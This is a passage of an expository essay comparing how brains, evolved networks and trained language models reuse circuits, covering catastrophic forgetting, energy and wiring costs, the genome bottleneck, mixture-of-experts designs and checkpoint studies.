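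A toy example with a single weight, *w*, shows why training on a new task can worsen performance on an old one. Suppose the error is (*w* − 1)² on the old task and (*w* − 3)² on the new one. Training on the old task sets *w* to 1. Training only on the new task then moves *w* to 3, which raises the error on the old task from 0 to 4. Training on both tasks together gives *w* = 2, with an error of 1 on each. With a separate weight for each task, both errors could be 0.

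Han and colleagues suggest that capable models develop specialized neurons because of this kind of interference. A network learning many tasks at once does better if improving at one doesn't make it worse at another. But when two tasks need the same operation, one weight can serve both without conflict, so interference discourages sharing only where the tasks' needs differ.

Natural selection protects an old ability for as long as it matters. An ape that gained a little grammar but lost its sight would have left few descendants. Abilities that stop mattering can disappear, as sight has in some cave fish. Networks can likewise lose abilities that their new training data doesn't require. But selection acts on an animal's vision in every generation, while developers have to remember to include examples of each ability they want to keep. When they don't, the network can forget old abilities,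 so a part that gains a new use is less likely to keep its old one. The usual remedy is replay, in which developers mix some of the original data into the new training.

The type of training matters too. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two in a three-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the new task faster but disrupted more of the old circuits and caused more forgetting. If reinforcement learning has the same advantage in much larger models, more of an old map of a model's circuits should remain accurate after gains that come from it.

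When a model trained on new data apparently loses an old ability, the circuit behind that ability may still work. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of this forgetting to the model's last stage, which converts internal activity into a choice of word. The damage was concentrated in the numbers for words that rarely appeared in the new data. Adjusting one training setting for this stage alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven setups, with models of up to 12 billion parameters.

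### Wiring and energy

A brain has to supply its tissue with energy and keep its connections reasonably short. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A separate circuit for every skill would need more tissue, which is a reason to reuse existing circuits. But firing also takes a lot of energy, and specialized circuits let most neurons stay quiet during any one task. The need to save energy could therefore favour either sharing or specialization.

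Neither pressure applies to an ordinary transformer, because running it takes about the same computation whichever neurons are active, and training doesn't penalize long connections. Han and colleagues point out that specialization appeared in their models anyway, so a brain-like division of labour doesn't require a limited supply of energy.

Reuse is probably easier in trained networks than in brains because long connections need no extra wiring. In a transformer, any component can use the output of any component in an earlier layer through the shared stream. But because a long connection is as easy to make as a short one, it doesn't show that the part at the other end was hard to replace, so Anderson's argument that long connections are evidence of fixed workings fails for these networks.

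### Fitting a brain through a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador described another difference in 2019. A genome is far too small to list a brain's connections. Suppose a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections in total. Identifying the neuron each connection leads to takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is about 137 billion, so the full list would need 3.7 quadrillion bits. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth at most two bits, so it can hold about six billion bits. Even if every letter were about the brain, the list would be roughly 600,000 times too long to fit.

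A genome therefore has to encode rules that each apply to a great many cells, such as which chemical signals a growing nerve fibre should follow. A small mutation can enlarge a region or repeat a structure, but it may not be able to make a precise change to one circuit deep in the cortex. Evolution is therefore more likely to keep the general plan of an old brain and enlarge or copy parts of it.

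Training has no such bottleneck, because a network's file stores every weight separately. In this respect networks are freer to abandon an old plan. But developers can also start a new model from the complete set of an old model's weights, whereas parents can't pass their learned connections to a child. When they do, the new model inherits everything the old one learned, and reuse becomes more likely than it is in evolution.

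### Models without ancestors

Developers often train a new model from random weights, sometimes with a new design. Such a model may learn from text similar to an older model's, but it has no ancestor in the biological sense, so it can't reuse the older model's circuits. It may still develop similar ones independently, as bats and birds both evolved wings.

How similar trained networks are depends on whether one compares their answers or their circuits. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) describes small networks that learned the same task from 32 different random starting points. All 32 ended up with distinct circuits. The circuits kept reorganizing after the networks had mastered the task, a change that was not visible in their answers.

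The large models that Han and colleagues studied were much more alike at a coarser level. The pattern of which tasks shared neurons was broadly similar across four model families, with an average correlation between models of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Someone studying a new model would therefore have to find the individual neurons again, but could reasonably expect arithmetic and code to share some.

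Designers can also decide in advance how much sharing to allow. Some models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. *EMO* (2026) describes one that makes all the words in a document draw on the same pool of experts. Groups of experts came to specialize in subjects, and the full model performed as well as a standard one. Evolution can't redesign a brain this way, because every intermediate animal has to survive.

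### Networks that researchers breed

Some researchers breed networks by testing a population, keeping the best and copying those with random changes. These networks are a useful intermediate case because they develop through selection, as brains did, but researchers can inspect every connection.

In 2008 Eduardo Izquierdo and Thomas Buhrmann evolved a small circuit that could make one simulated body walk and steer another towards a chemical. The circuit had no separate modules and no signal to switch between the tasks, and the same neurons handled both. In 2018 Madhavun Candadai and Izquierdo described another evolved agent that reused its neurons, and distinguished sharing the same wiring from sharing the same patterns of activity. However, these researchers selected for circuits that could do several things with few neurons, so their results show that selection can produce reuse but not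 that it usually does.

Selection may be less likely to produce shared parts when it penalizes connections. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved networks to recognize patterns on the left and right sides of a small artificial retina. When they selected only for accuracy, the networks mostly mixed the processing of the two sides. When they also penalized connections, the networks tended to split into separate modules. This suggests that language models are more likely to share parts between tasks when their connections aren't penalized, at least if nothing else keeps the tasks apart.

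In *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) compared selection with gradient descent. A network with about 10 hidden neurons had to compute five simple logic functions, and extra signals adjusted its neurons for each function. The hardest was XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

At first, each neuron's output could only rise as its input rose. The evolved networks got stuck computing XOR correctly for only three of the four input pairs, even when evolution ran ten times as long. Gradient descent learned all five functions with the same kind of neuron, typically in 190 steps. The researchers then let the neurons' output rise and fall in waves for XOR, and evolution succeeded in all 30 runs, typically within 14 generations.

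Evolution succeeded once it had a suitable kind of part, while gradient descent could also make an unsuitable kind work by adjusting many weights together. This fits the idea that training depends less on inherited parts than evolution does. But the two methods also set the weights differently. In the bred networks, a second small network generated the connections, somewhat as a genome does, while gradient descent adjusted the weights directly. Another evolutionary method, which Claret and colleagues tried on the same design as gradient descent, scored 76.7% against gradient descent's 100%. Some of the difficulty may therefore have come from the indirect encoding. The networks also had only 10 neurons, so the result may not hold for a brain or a language model.

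### Which use came first?

Developers can save a copy of a network at any stage of training. Researchers can then switch off one part of the copy, test the copy, restore the part and try another. These methods make reuse much easier to detect, but they don't make it more or less likely. Researchers can also compare copies from different stages to check which use of a part came first, which Anderson's scans couldn't show.

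Li and Subramani examined ten such copies of OLMo-2-1B, a small model whose developers have released its training history. For most of the main stage of training, removing the circuit for the names task did much more damage than removing random parts. After a short final stage on selected data, it did only slightly more. A circuit's role can therefore change late in training, even when the model's design stays the same. On the other tasks, the model performed so close to chance for most of its training that it was hard to tell what their circuits were doing.

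Copies of a language model saved during training may not always show what a part was first used for, because the training data usually includes stories, arithmetic and computer code from the beginning. A part that serves all three may have developed for all of them at once, as Petrov and colleagues suggested could happen in children.
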